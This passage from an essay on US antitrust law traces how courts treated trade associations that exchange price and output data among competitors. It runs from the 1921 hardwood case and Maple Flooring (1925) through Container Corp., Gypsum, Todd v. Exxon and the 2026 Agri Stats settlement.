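His warning also conflicts with his claim that the Plan was harmless. If 365 mills with a third of the output could not control prices, then neither could one company that bought all 365. It would face the same 8,500 outside mills and any new sawmill that a farmer set up beside his woods. Brandeis could have avoided this conflict by arguing that a merged company would keep buying mills, as the great trusts had done. He could also have meant a different sort of power. A company that owns the only sawmill in each of several hundred small towns has great power over workers and local politics,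 even if it has none over the price of oak. He probably had this partly in mind, since he mentioned employees and the community, but such power has little to do with restraint of trade in lumber.

The warning had some historical support. Smythe's *The Supreme Court and the Trusts* reports that some scholars blame the Great Merger Movement, which fell in the middle of the period from 1870 to 1920, on antitrust policy and the Court's early decisions. On this view, firms that could no longer fix prices together merged to get the same result. Smythe also notes that the movement took place across most of the industrialized world, so American court decisions cannot be the whole explanation.

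The hardwood mills did not become a trust. In the 1930s, when the trade was under a federal code, Time magazine reported that its association, the Hardwood Manufacturers' Institute, had 5,800 members. Brandeis counted mills rather than members, and the two counts may cover different areas, but no industry with 5,800 members has consolidated much. This is not a fair test of his argument, for two reasons. Buying out hundreds of owners was difficult whether or not the law allowed the reports. The ban's effect on other trades was also short-lived, because in 1925 the Court approved the maple flooring makers' milder exchange, with Brandeis and Holmes in the majority of six, according to Ballotpedia's *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States (1925)*.

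### Scholars on Brandeis and small business

Later critics have mostly attacked the dissent's preference for small firms. Orbach and Campbell Rebling (2012), in *The Antitrust Curse of Bigness*, argue that Brandeis and William Douglas, who joined the Court after him, wrote a distrust of large companies into early antitrust law that survived even after judges turned to economics. Hovenkamp (2023) associates Brandeis's small firms with "obsolete technologies" and describes an "efficiency dilemma" in his thinking, in which a law that protects small producers may have to keep buyers from the lower prices of large ones. *The Invention of Antitrust* (2023) cites a 1956 *Yale Law Journal* article that was already re-examining this problem.

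Law & Liberty's *The Rotten Roots of Neo-Brandeisian Antitrust* traces the problems it sees in that movement to Brandeis's Chicago Board of Trade opinion, which he cited in the hardwood case. In that opinion, he favored the rule partly because it helped country merchants. The article objects that markets ordinarily penalize less efficient firms, so helping small merchants survive can work against competition.

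This criticism damages the merger argument more than the argument about ignorance. A small mill that underprices its oak because it doesn't know the market price may be efficient, and telling it the price does not subsidize it. But if a large company could saw hardwood much more cheaply than the small mills, the public might have gained from the consolidation that Brandeis feared. Hoyt thought so, and believed that in industries making a uniform machine product, efficiency might keep growing until one company supplied the world. He defended trade associations as another useful form of large-scale organization, while Brandeis defended them in the hope of preventing that kind of consolidation.

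His defenders answer that he had a theory of competition, not just a fondness for small firms. Adelstein, in *The Last Autonomist*, places him in a tradition of "autonomists", who thought markets left to themselves made companies too large. The fullest defense is Gerald Berk's 2009 book on Brandeis, which Mehrotra (2011) reviews favorably in *Book Review. Louis D. Brandeis and the Making of Regulated Competition, 1900-1932*. Berk calls Brandeis's program "regulated competition" and presents it as a third way between breaking up large companies and letting a government agency manage them. Brandeis and his allies doubted that high fixed costs always required enormous factories. They thought that with the right institutions, cartels could turn into associations whose members learned from one another.

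In Berk's account, the Federal Trade Commission did much of the teaching. It held conferences for whole trades, circulated methods of measuring costs and developed standards against which firms could compare themselves. Mehrotra has small reservations, mainly that Berk makes economists of the time look more uniform than they were. The account has a larger weakness as a defense of the dissent, because the commission's work differed from what Gadd did. Comparing methods of calculating costs under a public agency's supervision resembles Eddy's blank cost schedule, but Gadd mailed out every member's sales with the customer's name and told the members that prices should go up. Someone can admire the commission's work and still agree with Clarke about Gadd's.

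Brandeis cared whether cooperation was voluntary. Kirat and Marty describe his opposition in 1935 to the National Industrial Recovery Act. They trace the Act to proposals to make coordination through trade associations immune from antitrust suits and binding on every firm in an industry. The hardwood code issued under the Act had production controls and fixed minimum prices. According to Time, members cheated surprisingly little, but some did, particularly on prices. If mills undercut prices that were backed by law, it is hard to believe that Gadd's letters had kept 365 voluntary members acting together.

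### Premises that depend on many small firms

Some of Brandeis's premises hold in any market, however many sellers it has. Exchanging information is not in itself an agreement on price. Sellers who know the trade's stocks and output can plan better. Prices may rise after an exchange because some sellers had been charging less than buyers were willing to pay. And there should be a justification for any law that forbids rivals to cooperate in ways it would permit if they merged.

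Brandeis's more important premises depend on conditions like those in the hardwood trade. He could treat Gadd's advice as harmless because no member had the power to enforce it. Buyers could turn to thousands of outside mills when members asked too much. Backwoods sellers lacked market knowledge that the few large companies in a concentrated trade usually have. The mills also ignored warnings about output partly because there were so many of them, and each could assume that cutting its own production would make no difference and that running a night shift would go unnoticed.

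Public access falls somewhere in between. Buyers always benefit from knowing what others pay, but when there are few sellers, publicity can also discourage discounts by quickly exposing them to rivals. Brandeis listed openness among the Plan's virtues without considering this danger, which was slight in a trade with 9,000 mills.

Brandeis's warning about mergers is the premise that applies least well to other trades. It assumes firms small enough that consolidation would create a new and dangerous power, but in a trade with four large firms, that power already exists. The largest firm's advice may be exactly what Brandeis called equivalent to command, and by his own definition of restraint the four would have much less freedom to share their plans than the hardwood mills had.

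## Maple Flooring and the line the Court drew by 1925

Under the hardwood ruling, trade associations could not urge members to hold back output while exchanging detailed reports. The ruling did not settle whether a group could exchange reports if it urged nothing. Of the next three cases, the first concerned sellers who had put their duties to one another in a contract, and the other two came closer to that question.

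### The linseed oil makers' contract

In June 1923 the Court ruled against twelve linseed oil makers who subscribed to the same information bureau. According to the Court's summary in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Assn. et al. v. United States* (1925), their contract required each member to file a schedule of his prices and terms. He promised not to charge less without immediately notifying the bureau, which told the other members. He also had to telegraph every variation in price, with the name of the prospective buyer, and report his carload sales daily. A member who broke the contract forfeited money. The members kept all the reports confidential, including from buyers.

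A member who made an offer and lost the order could have the bureau ask all the other members what they had quoted that buyer, and they had to answer. This let sellers check any story like the one Eddy's farmer told the lumber yards.

Eddy had wanted bidders to announce their price cuts in time for rivals to match them. The linseed oil makers required this by contract.

Justice James McReynolds wrote for a unanimous Court. He reasoned that a business acting alone may do much as it likes, but rivals may not combine when the "necessary tendency" of their arrangement is to destroy competition. The government therefore did not have to show that the price of linseed oil had risen. Holmes and Brandeis, who had dissented in favor of the hardwood mills, joined the opinion. Brandeis had based that dissent on the absence of coercion, but the linseed members had agreed to pay penalties for disobedience.

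### The flooring makers' earlier plans

In March 1923 the government sued 22 members of a trade association, all makers of maple, beech and birch flooring. All but two had their main offices in Michigan, Minnesota or Wisconsin. The government estimated that they made 70 percent of the country's output in 1922, down from an average of 74.2 percent over five years. Thirty-eight companies outside the association reported a capacity of 238.6 million feet, against the members' 158.4 million, so the members' share of output was much larger than their share of capacity. If those figures are right, the other companies could have expanded production considerably when members charged too much.

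The association had existed in one form or another since 1905, and it had at times done more than issue reports. From 1913 its articles allotted each member a percentage of total shipments. A member who shipped more than his share paid $3 for every thousand feet over it, which went to members who had shipped less. In July 1916 the members added a minimum price, set at average cost plus a profit of up to 10 percent. Anyone who sold below it owed the association 10 percent of the sale. They sent the plan to the Federal Trade Commission, which never replied. When one member's lawyers warned that the plan was illegal, the association's secretary, George Keehn, answered that submitting it to the commission took care of all legal questions in the meantime.

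The members dropped the minimum-price plan in February 1920, and at the same meeting they voted to begin weekly reports of sales. In January 1921 they tried a "minimum price basis" with a 5 percent profit and no penalties. The Justice Department called it a flagrant violation of the Sherman Act, and the members withdrew it the next month. The articles they adopted in March 1922 disclaimed any control over prices or output and provided for regular surveys of the members' average cost.

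The government saw this as one scheme that changed its name whenever it ran into legal trouble. In *Brief and Argument for Appellants*, Newman, Poppenhusen and colleagues (1924) replied for the association that nobody had ever enforced the minimum prices. They pointed out that between 1919 and 1921 the price of the lowest grade of flooring rose from $45 to $150 a thousand feet and then fell to $15, which a successful cartel would be unlikely to want.

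Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the majority, thought the history might even count in the members' favor, since it could show that they kept within the law's boundaries "as rapidly as those boundaries were marked out" by the courts. Some of the record supports him. The members suspended their reports for several months in 1920 after McCall ruled against the hardwood mills, and again for a few weeks after the Supreme Court upheld his ruling.

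The quotas fit Stone's account less well. He wrote that the members abandoned them in March 1920, but Keehn described the payments in letters later that year as merely "held in abeyance". In September 1921 Keehn circulated draft articles that would have revived the payments at $4 a thousand feet. The draft apparently failed because two companies wanted larger shares, so the end of the quotas is weak evidence that the members had reformed.

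Justice Stone held that the members' past plans mattered only if they proved a continuing purpose to restrain trade, or if the present association's activities would necessarily restrain it. The government had conceded that the members abandoned those plans, and it did not claim that they now had an agreement on prices. It therefore had to prove that the reports themselves were unlawful, whatever the members intended.

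### Average cost

The association calculated an average cost of making flooring and sent it to every member. Stone thought the case depended on this practice, because without it the other activities could have no real effect on prices.

Keehn started with the price of rough lumber in five to ten recent sales. He measured waste through test runs in which selected members turned a measured quantity of lumber into flooring. A questionnaire supplied the costs of manufacturing and selling, including 6 percent interest on the value of the plant. Until July 1923 he also added 5 percent for "contingencies", the same percentage that the withdrawn plan of January 1921 had allowed for profit.

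The result was an average for all flooring, which Keehn and a committee then divided among the different grades and widths. A batch of rough lumber yields both fine and poor boards, so no one can say exactly what either kind cost. Even so, the government found the divisions hard to explain as costs. One chart put clear maple flooring (the best grade) of a single thickness at $80 to $90, depending on its width. When lumber rose by about $11 a thousand feet, some items on the next chart rose by as much as $19 and others not at all. Keehn admitted at trial that one such difference depended partly on supply and demand. The government concluded that his cost estimate was really a price list.

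Its second objection would apply even to an honest average. About half of the members owned timber and sawmills, while the rest bought their lumber, so their costs surely differed. Competition depends on mills with lower costs undercutting the others. If every mill started its pricing from the same average, buyers would lose those lower prices.

Stone agreed that average costs could help rivals fix prices, but found the record "barren of evidence" that the present association had used them that way. Brandeis had used the same words about the hardwood mills. Stone also said that neither side had proved what accounting principle determined the division of costs among grades, so he could infer nothing from it. This was generous to the association, because the government had argued at length that the division followed no principle of cost. But the government had the burden of proof, and a doubtful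 figure did not prove an agreement.

Eddy's cost schedule had left the amounts blank, and the flooring makers filled them in with an average. A firm can use an average to see whether its own costs are high, but every rival can also see that average when setting prices.

### A delivered price for Massachusetts

Buyers of maple flooring usually wanted to know what it would cost delivered to their town, so Keehn compiled a book of freight rates from Cadillac, Michigan, to several thousand places. The table follows one item, clear maple flooring 13/16 inch thick and 2¼ inches wide, from the May 1922 charts to a customer in Massachusetts.

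| Step | Dollars per thousand feet |
|---|---|
| Rough lumber, a mixture of three grades | 42.05 |
| Lumber needed after 19.2 percent waste | 52.04 |
| Manufacturing and selling, less income from scrap | 17.99 |
| Contingencies, at 5 percent | 3.50 |
| Average cost of all flooring (the last three lines) | 73.53 |
| "Average cost" assigned to this grade and width | 90.00 |
| Freight from Cadillac at 43 cents per hundred pounds | 8.50 |
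| **Delivered in Massachusetts (the last two lines)** | **98.50** |

A thousand feet of this flooring weighed about 2,000 pounds, so the exact freight was $8.60, which the book rounded to the nearest quarter.

Every member could arrive at the same delivered total of $98.50 for Massachusetts, whatever he paid the railroad. Under the old plan, members had added freight to a minimum price, and the government thought they were still doing so under another name. The books of May 1922 and February 1923 printed the delivered totals. After the government sued, Keehn removed the totals but left the two figures to be added, which the trial judge compared to giving a manufacturer two and two instead of four.

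Stone considered the freight-rate book useful and legitimate. Railroad agents in small mill towns were slow to quote rates, so a seller who waited for them could not give his customer a prompt price. The rates from Cadillac were close to those from most of the members' mills, and members also sold at a mill price, without freight, to any buyer who asked. These are good answers for the mills in Michigan and Wisconsin, but weaker ones for the member at Tupper Lake, New York, which was much closer to Boston than Cadillac was and would have gained by charging freight from Michigan.

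The more important question was whether members charged the figures in the book. Government investigators examined the reports for the week ending January 6, 1923, when the chart put this item at $95. They took each delivered price and subtracted the freight from Cadillac. Of the 435,002 feet that members had sold, 51 percent came out at exactly $95, 45 percent at more, and 4 percent at less. This looks like the effect of a minimum price.

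This was one item in a single week, though it made up about 35 percent of the members' production. The association's lawyers wanted to deduct sellers' commissions as well, which would have brought many of the $95 sales down to about $93. The government's argument about the charts suggests another explanation. If Keehn set his "costs" by looking at the market, prices might match his chart because the chart had followed prices. But he had issued that chart in October, and it would be odd for an independent market to settle on exactly the same dollar in January.

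Stone wrote that the evidence failed to establish uniform prices and that the government had not seriously urged the point before the Court. But the government's lawyers had denied in writing that they had dropped the point. They claimed that the association had made prices much more uniform than free competition would have, though not identical. Stone did not discuss their tabulations. He relied on undisputed evidence that members' prices were fair and usually lower than outsiders', and on the trial court's admission that it could not measure the association's effect on prices.

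### Reports of past sales and stocks

Each member sent Keehn a weekly report of his sales, giving the date, quantity, grade, delivered price, average freight and commission. Each month he also reported his production, stocks, new orders and unfilled orders. The government contended that every member could follow the business of every other from these reports.

Stone replied that all the sales were "past and closed transactions". The reports gave no current quotations or customers' names. Trade journals that reached 90 to 95 percent of the members' customers published the statistics. The association also sent them to the Department of Commerce, which included them in its monthly survey of business, and to the Federal Reserve and other banks. Stone saw no essential difference between these figures and the ones people in the grain, cotton and oil trades already read.

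Publishing the statistics was an improvement on the hardwood Plan, whose secretary mailed his weekly reports only to sellers. Maple flooring buyers could see when prices were falling and bargain accordingly. One manufacturer testified that he sometimes felt good until the statistics came, and then felt "sick" and cut his price. But another, pressed by the government's lawyer, agreed that if he was selling at $90 and the reports showed others getting $95, he would raise his price to $95 as soon as his stocks allowed.

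Stone's claim that the reports did not identify the members was weaker. Until July 19, 1923, more than four months after the government sued, the reports listed each sale with the number of the mill that had made it. They arrived weekly, far more often than the detection-lag formula requires for 22 sellers. A member who knew which number belonged to which mill had all the information needed to police his rivals.

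The numbers disappeared that July, but the reports still listed each sale separately instead of giving members aggregated data. They also grouped the sales by region. Five groups contained 21 mills, three to six in each. The government showed that Keehn had always listed each group's mills in numerical order, and argued that he was still doing so. It used this order to put a mill's number beside nearly every price in a report of average prices for September 1923. In the weekly lists it could identify only some sales with certainty, mainly the first and last in each group. Even so, a member who knew the trade could probably have guessed many of the rest.

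Newman and colleagues also argued that the price information was stale, because the sales in the weekly reports were based on quotations one to four weeks old. That might have made it useless for matching a rival's current offer to a particular builder, but it would still have been recent enough to expose a rival who regularly charged less than the chart.

### Meetings in Chicago

Members usually met at the Congress Hotel in Chicago. According to Keehn, they began at about eleven, stopped for lunch, and finished by three, when many went to a baseball game.

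Before 1922 a committee had sent the members written analyses of the market, and the association held only a few meetings a year. After the hardwood decision, the association's lawyer advised that nobody should interpret the statistics or predict prices. The committee disappeared, and the members began to meet almost every month. The government found the timing suspicious and argued that the members were now doing in conversation what the committee had done on paper. A former sales manager testified that he had gone to the meetings for information that would help him decide what to do with his prices.

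Stone noted that the members had stopped discussing prices in their meetings after the linseed oil decision, on their lawyers' advice. Several witnesses admitted that individuals talked about future prices outside the meetings. But the government did not claim that any of them had reached an understanding, express or implied, there or anywhere else, and Stone considered that decisive. In the hardwood case, by contrast, Gadd had urged firmness and restraint in his letters. No one at the flooring association seems to have written anything comparable under the 1922 articles.

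### Stone's rule and the dissents

Stone accepted that exchanging information tends to make prices more uniform and production steadier, but he denied that this was a restraint of trade. A manufacturer who decides to make less after learning that the trade has a large surplus is competing intelligently. The restraint begins when competitors use the information for "concerted action" that limits one another's freedom.

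The Court ruled narrowly that members of an association may openly collect and circulate figures on cost, production, past prices, stocks and approximate freight, and may meet to discuss them, as long as they neither reach nor attempt any agreement or concerted action on prices, output or competition. Stone added that each case depended on its own facts. He did not say whether associations could lawfully circulate customers' names or current quotations, and his statement of the rule did not mention whether sellers had to be anonymous.

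To rule for the flooring makers, Justice Stone had to explain the two earlier cases. He described the hardwood decision as resting "squarely" on a combined effort to cut production and raise prices. That is a fair account of most of Justice Clarke's opinion, but it omits Clarke's remark that genuine competitors do not send each other daily reports on their business. If that remark had been law, the flooring makers would have had a much weaker defense. After 1925 it was difficult to argue that disclosure alone proved a conspiracy.

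Chief Justice William Howard Taft and Justice Edward Sanford dissented in a single sentence. They thought the evidence brought the flooring makers substantially within the hardwood and linseed oil rulings, and they noted that the majority did not question the authority of those rulings. They disagreed with Stone about the evidence, since everyone claimed to be applying the same rule.

McReynolds went further in a separate dissent. He saw "carefully developed plans to cut down normal competition" and thought that anyone who understood greed could predict the outcome. The members' declarations that they meant no harm made him more suspicious. He thought the government should not have to wait until competition was gone before asking a court to act. This argument is the strongest criticism of Stone's approach, because a group that learns to follow a common price without promising anything may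 leave no agreement for a court to find. But McReynolds offered no way to tell such a group from one whose members merely wanted to know the state of the market.

The trial court had dissolved the association and enjoined the activities the government complained of. The Supreme Court reversed that decree without issuing a narrower injunction. Keeping mill numbers out of the reports and sending the figures to the trade journals therefore remained voluntary concessions, though a sensible lawyer would have advised the flooring makers to continue both.

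### The cement makers' reports

On the same day, in an opinion also by Stone, the Court approved the practices of nineteen cement makers in the Northeast. They shared production figures and freight rates, but they also exchanged information about particular customers.

A contractor could reserve cement for a named job at a fixed price without having to take it. He could demand delivery if the market price rose and buy at the lower price if it fell. Some contractors reserved the full amount for one job from several makers and used the surplus elsewhere. The makers reported these contracts to each other, which let them spot duplicates and refuse deliveries that the job did not need. They also shared reports on customers who were slow to pay. Stone held that sellers may exchange information to protect themselves from fraud, and that each maker remained free to decide what to do with it.

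Cement prices were much more uniform than flooring prices. Stone accepted economists' testimony that a standard product sold to well-informed buyers will tend toward one price under active competition. It will also tend toward one price under a successful cartel, so uniform prices alone could not show whether the cement makers were competing or colluding.

### The four cases compared

| | Hardwood (1921) | Linseed oil (1923) | Maple flooring (1925) | Cement (1925) |
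|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members and market share** | 365, with a third of output | 12, with a large part of the supply | 22, with 70 percent of output | 19 in the Northeast |
| **Identification** | Sellers and buyers | Sellers and prospective buyers | Mills by number until July 1923, then by region | Contractors and their jobs |
| **Past or future** | Past sales, current price lists, forecasts | Current prices and offers, recent sales | Past sales, stocks, average costs | Existing contracts, output, stocks |
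| **Access for buyers** | Reports mailed only to sellers, with copies to the government | None | Trade journals and government | Job and credit reports exchanged among members |
| **Sanctions** | Loss of membership for not reporting | Forfeits of money | None under the 1922 articles | No agreement proved |
| **Result** | Condemned, 6 to 3 | Condemned, unanimously | Approved, 6 to 3 | Approved, 6 to 3 |

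The Court looked for evidence of what the members had promised or urged one another to do, and found it in the first two cases but not in the last two. Market share does not explain the results. The flooring makers' share of their trade was more than twice the hardwood mills', and their association had about a seventeenth as many members, so by the economists' reasoning they were far better placed to keep prices up. Stone recorded their 70 percent share and drew no conclusion from it.

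### Different facts or different Justices

The simplest explanation for the change after 1921 is that the flooring makers had behaved better. They had no one like Gadd, they published their statistics, and they left customers' names out. They were also able to study two Supreme Court opinions before trial, and they changed their practices in response. The government helped them by conceding that they had made no agreement, which it had never conceded about the hardwood mills.

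The Court's membership had also changed. Of the six Justices who condemned the hardwood Plan, Clarke, William Day and Mahlon Pitney had left by 1923, and George Sutherland, Pierce Butler and Sanford had joined. McKenna, who had dissented with Brandeis, retired in January 1925. Stone replaced him on March 2, and the maple flooring case was reargued the next day. Stone had been Attorney General when the case was first argued in December, so he ruled against a suit his own department had pressed.

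Holmes and Brandeis voted for the associations in both 1921 and 1925, and Taft and McReynolds voted against them both times. Willis Van Devanter was the only Justice who switched sides between the two cases. Sutherland and Butler voted with Stone in 1925. If Clarke, Day and Pitney had still been on the Court and had agreed with Taft, the flooring makers would have lost five to four.

That calculation assumes that the three would have seen no important difference between the cases, but Van Devanter evidently saw one. The Justices who approved the flooring association were also not ready to approve every exchange of information. All of them except Stone, who was not yet on the Court, had joined the unanimous ruling against the linseed oil makers two years earlier. The facts are therefore enough to explain why the two cases came out differently. The new members probably mattered more to how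 the Court treated doubtful evidence, such as the $95 sales and the mills listed in their usual order. Clarke had been willing to infer an agreement from the hardwood mills' dealings with each other, but Stone, with fewer incriminating letters in front of him, was not.

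## What later courts kept and changed

Justice Stone's 1925 rule let rivals share figures as long as they did not use them to act together on prices or output or to restrain competition. This was enough to judge an association that only issued reports. Over the next fifty years, the Supreme Court also considered sellers who agreed on how to announce their prices and sellers whose only agreement was to answer one another's questions.

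### Sugar refiners who promised to keep to their announced prices

The Sugar Institute came before the Supreme Court in 1936, when its fifteen member companies supplied 70 to 80 percent of the refined sugar consumed in the country. According to the syllabus of *Sugar Institute, Inc. v. United States* (1936), each member had agreed to announce its prices and terms publicly in advance and to keep to them strictly until it publicly changed them. This is close to Eddy's definition of an open price. A refiner could lawfully do this on its own, but by promising it to one another, the fifteen refiners had given up the freedom to make a particular buyer a better offer.

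The Justices objected to the steps members took to secure "undeviating adherence" to announced prices, not to the announcements themselves, which had been the custom of the trade before the Institute existed. They said that publicity should not be confined to closed transactions. Eddy had feared that a court would treat any such announcement as a promise, but the Court let refiners go on announcing future prices as long as they did not promise to keep to them.

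The Institute had also withheld some of its statistics from buyers. The Court barred the refiners from sharing statistics only among themselves when buyers had a legitimate interest in them, but it exempted confidential matters that were no proper concern of buyers. The refiners therefore had to make the statistics covered by the ruling available to buyers if they shared them with one another, whereas the flooring makers had published their figures voluntarily.

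The Court added that competitors may cooperate to remove abuses in their trade, even if those abuses are legal. But a good purpose does not excuse an unreasonable restraint, and the refiners' rules restricted much more than the secret rebates they were meant to stop.

### Box makers who answered each other's questions

The makers of corrugated boxes in the southeastern United States had no institute, secretary or weekly report. Eighteen companies shipped about 90 percent of the boxes from the region's plants. When one wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked, and the rival usually answered, expecting the same in return. These exchanges were irregular, and often a company could have found the price in its own records or learned it from the customer. The trial judge found no agreement to stabilize prices and dismissed the government's suit.

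Justice William Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, reversed the trial court in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). He held that the companies' understanding that each would tell a rival its prices when asked was the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires. He also found that these exchanges had kept prices within a narrow range, because a company that knew a rival's price usually matched it. Boxes made to the same specifications were alike, and customers ordered only what they needed immediately, so a price cut that rivals matched won no extra business and left everyone sharing the same orders "at a lower return".

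Between 1955 and 1963 box prices had tended to fall, the number of manufacturers had risen from 30 to 51, and anyone with $50,000 to $75,000 could open a plant. Douglas ruled against the box makers anyway, because stabilizing prices is illegal even when they are falling, and some surviving competition is no defense. By the detection-lag formula, 18 sellers can sustain a high price if they learn of a secret cut within about six months, and the box makers could learn of one by asking a competitor. But the formula assumes that no new sellers enter. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with John Harlan and Potter Stewart, thought that the smaller and newer companies were at least as likely to cut prices as to go along with the large ones. He wanted the government to prove that the exchange was meant to restrain price competition or had done so.

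Abe Fortas joined the majority because he thought the government had proved that the exchange affected prices. There was evidence that in some periods when companies stopped exchanging prices, unusually sharp price cuts followed. This is the best evidence in the case, since it compares the same trade with and without the exchange. It is not conclusive, because companies about to start a price war would also have stopped answering their rivals' questions.

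Douglas said the arrangement resembled the hardwood and linseed oil schemes. The comparison with the hardwood mills is loose, because the box makers had no one like Gadd urging them to be firm. Clarke had relied mainly on the mills' purpose, whereas Douglas condemned the box makers for their effect on prices without finding that they had intended it. His ruling also conflicts with Brandeis's view that a combination is illegal only if it coerces someone, because he condemned the arrangement while accepting that any box maker was free to withdraw.

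The order that followed, in *United States v. Container Corp. of America* (M.D.N.C. 1970), forbade the box makers to exchange the prices of specific sales to identified customers if the purpose or effect was to stabilize prices or restrain price competition. That condition made it narrower than McCall's order against the hardwood mills.

### Gypsum and the kind of market

Douglas had cited the per se rule but analyzed the market as a judge would under the rule of reason, so lawyers could not tell which he had applied. The Court resolved the question in a 1975 banking case, holding that exchanging price information is not a per se violation. It gave its reasons in a footnote to *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal case against makers of gypsum board. The Court wrote that exchanges of information among competitors do not always reduce competition and can increase it,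 and that the effect depends most prominently on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It added that exchanges of current prices are the most dangerous and that it had consistently condemned them.

The gypsum makers defended their calls to rivals on grounds Eddy would have recognized, saying they were checking whether buyers had told the truth about lower offers. A 1936 law restricts sellers from charging competing buyers different prices, but it lets a seller lower his price to one buyer to meet a rival's offer. In 1925 Stone had let cement makers exchange information to protect themselves from fraud. In 1978 the Court refused to exempt the gypsum makers' calls, because a seller who could check every claim of a lower offer would rarely cut his own price in response to a false one. It also ruled that prosecutors in a criminal case must prove intent, while in a civil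 case an unlawful purpose or a harmful effect is enough.

An example in a 2020 Competition Policy International article shows why market structure matters. A group of farmers had an understanding that they would tell each other how many animals they had, when they expected to sell them and how many they might raise. Information about future output is among the most sensitive that competitors can share, but nobody would have called this a restraint of trade, because a few neighbors could not affect the price of hogs.

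### Pay surveys at the oil companies

Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued fourteen oil and petrochemical companies that had 80 to 90 percent of the industry's revenue. She accused them of exchanging detailed data about the pay of their managers, professionals and technical staff to hold that pay down. The trial judge dismissed her complaint. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, revived it in *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, later a Supreme Court justice.

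Sotomayor wrote that the per se rule applies when the exchange is only evidence of secret price fixing, and that the rule of reason applies when the plaintiff attacks the exchange itself, as Todd did.

The companies argued, in effect, that a geologist at one firm does a different job from a geologist at another, so nobody could coordinate their pay. But the companies had made the jobs comparable by matching their own positions to benchmark jobs at Chevron and agreeing on adjustments for the differences. The survey treated one salary grade as worth 14 percent, so a job with half a grade more responsibility than the benchmark would count as 7 percent higher. Sotomayor reasoned that rivals who build such a system have themselves removed the obstacle to coordination. The hardwood association's inspectors had similarly made the mills' lumber comparable by checking that every mill graded its oak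 alike.

An outside consultant combined the figures, but a company could ask for data on as few as three competitors at a time. Company representatives met at least three times a year and discussed current and future salary budgets. The companies did not show the surveys to their employees, who might have used them to bargain. Sotomayor thought each of these features made the exchange more dangerous.

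Todd alleged that the exchange had cut Exxon's payroll for these employees by $20 million a year, on a budget of $800 million. The adjustment Exxon needed to keep up with its rivals' pay had fallen from 6.5 percent in 1991 to nothing in 1995. The trial judge took this to mean that Exxon had raised salaries to meet the competition. Sotomayor answered that salaries can rise every year and still rise less than they would have without the exchange. She was deciding only whether Todd could proceed, so the companies had not yet had to answer with evidence. The standard she applied to complaints was also more lenient than today's. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that make their claim plausible.

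### The questions a judge now asks

Taken together, these decisions give a judge five questions, in this order:

1. Did the rivals agree, even tacitly, on prices, output or pay? If they did, they have broken the per se rule, and the exchange is part of the evidence.
2. If not, did they agree to exchange information? An understanding that each will answer when asked is enough.
3. Could they move the market together? This depends on their combined share, how similar their products are, and whether customers can put off buying.
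4. What did they exchange? Current or future figures are riskier than old ones, named firms or sales are riskier than averages, and private reports are riskier than published ones. Frequent meetings add to the risk.
5. Did the exchange harm competition, or was it likely to, and do its benefits outweigh the harm? Proof of actual harm can make up for a small market share.

The U.S. delegation listed similar criteria in its contribution to the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010). It treated plans for new products as sensitive and preferred exchanges run by an intermediary. It also described "safety zones" the antitrust agencies set up for health care in 1996. Hospitals and doctors could share price and cost surveys if a third party managed them, the data were more than three months old, and every figure combined data from at least five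 providers, none accounting for more than 25 percent of it.

The safety zones' three-month delay gave little protection by itself. By the detection-lag formula, five sellers can police a high price with reports nearly two years old, so most of the protection came from averaging the data. The Justice Department withdrew the safety zones in 2023. According to Mondaq's *Crying Fowl*, it has since argued in private suits over pork and frozen potatoes that combining data does not make an exchange lawful and that even anonymous or old data may suppress competition. Published benchmarks can also raise antitrust problems. Three egg companies settled claims that they colluded to manipulate benchmark rates, according to Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States*.

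### Agri Stats

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected data from the country's main chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold it back to them. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023, and six states later joined. The complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes an arrangement much like the hardwood Plan, but run by an outside company. Agri Stats took figures directly from processors' accounting systems, audited them and converted them to common measures. To get the reports, processors had to provide complete data for every plant. The weekly chicken sales reports came out on Thursdays and covered the previous week. Agri Stats disguised some of the data but told processors which companies and plants were taking part.

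Agri Stats also sold advice like Gadd's, and the same employee often advised several competitors. An executive at Smithfield, a pork company, summed up the advice as "Just raise your price". In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that he would not increase chicken production because Agri Stats' information showed that nobody else would either. When a restaurant group asked for the reports, an Agri Stats employee refused, explaining that processors would not want to face a customer who knew their profits.

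No court ruled on these allegations, because the parties settled in May 2026, days before trial. Agri Stats admitted nothing, and its president told AP's *Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case* (2026) that the company had made the chicken industry more efficient. Under the proposed terms, which Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* sets out in detail, Agri Stats must:

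- stop giving processors its existing sales reports, or any other nonpublic sales data except in combined form;
- stop reporting production, cost and labor figures for individual companies or plants;
- use data at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if they reflect production decisions;
- sell its reports to any domestic buyer, for no more than the average price it charges a processor with a single plant;
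- accept a monitor for seven years.

An affiliate that already sells less detailed price reports to everyone may keep selling them. According to the Justice Department, an Antitrust Division official called it a "significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors that they consider too sensitive for anyone else. Justice Clarke had objected to the same practice in 1921.

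Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, said in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* that Agri Stats could still collect sensitive data and that processors now had a reason to publish more of it themselves. Another critic, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'*, complained that the deal merely lets giant retailers take part too. They have a point about publication, since Danish builders gained nothing when the government published concrete prices. The delays will not protect buyers much either, because the complaint names eight pork companies and, by the formula, eight sellers could police a price with reports a year old. The ban on company-level figures is the most valuable part of the settlement, because without those figures a processor cannot tell which rival to retaliate against.

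The settlement binds Agri Stats only if the district judge finds it in the public interest, after a public comment period that ran for 60 days from June 5, 2026. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that consumers in a separate class action asked in August for final approval of their own settlement with the company. That settlement would remove competitor-specific prices and some rankings from the company's reports. Neither settlement creates a precedent, because no judge has decided whether the old reports were illegal.

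### Software that recommends prices

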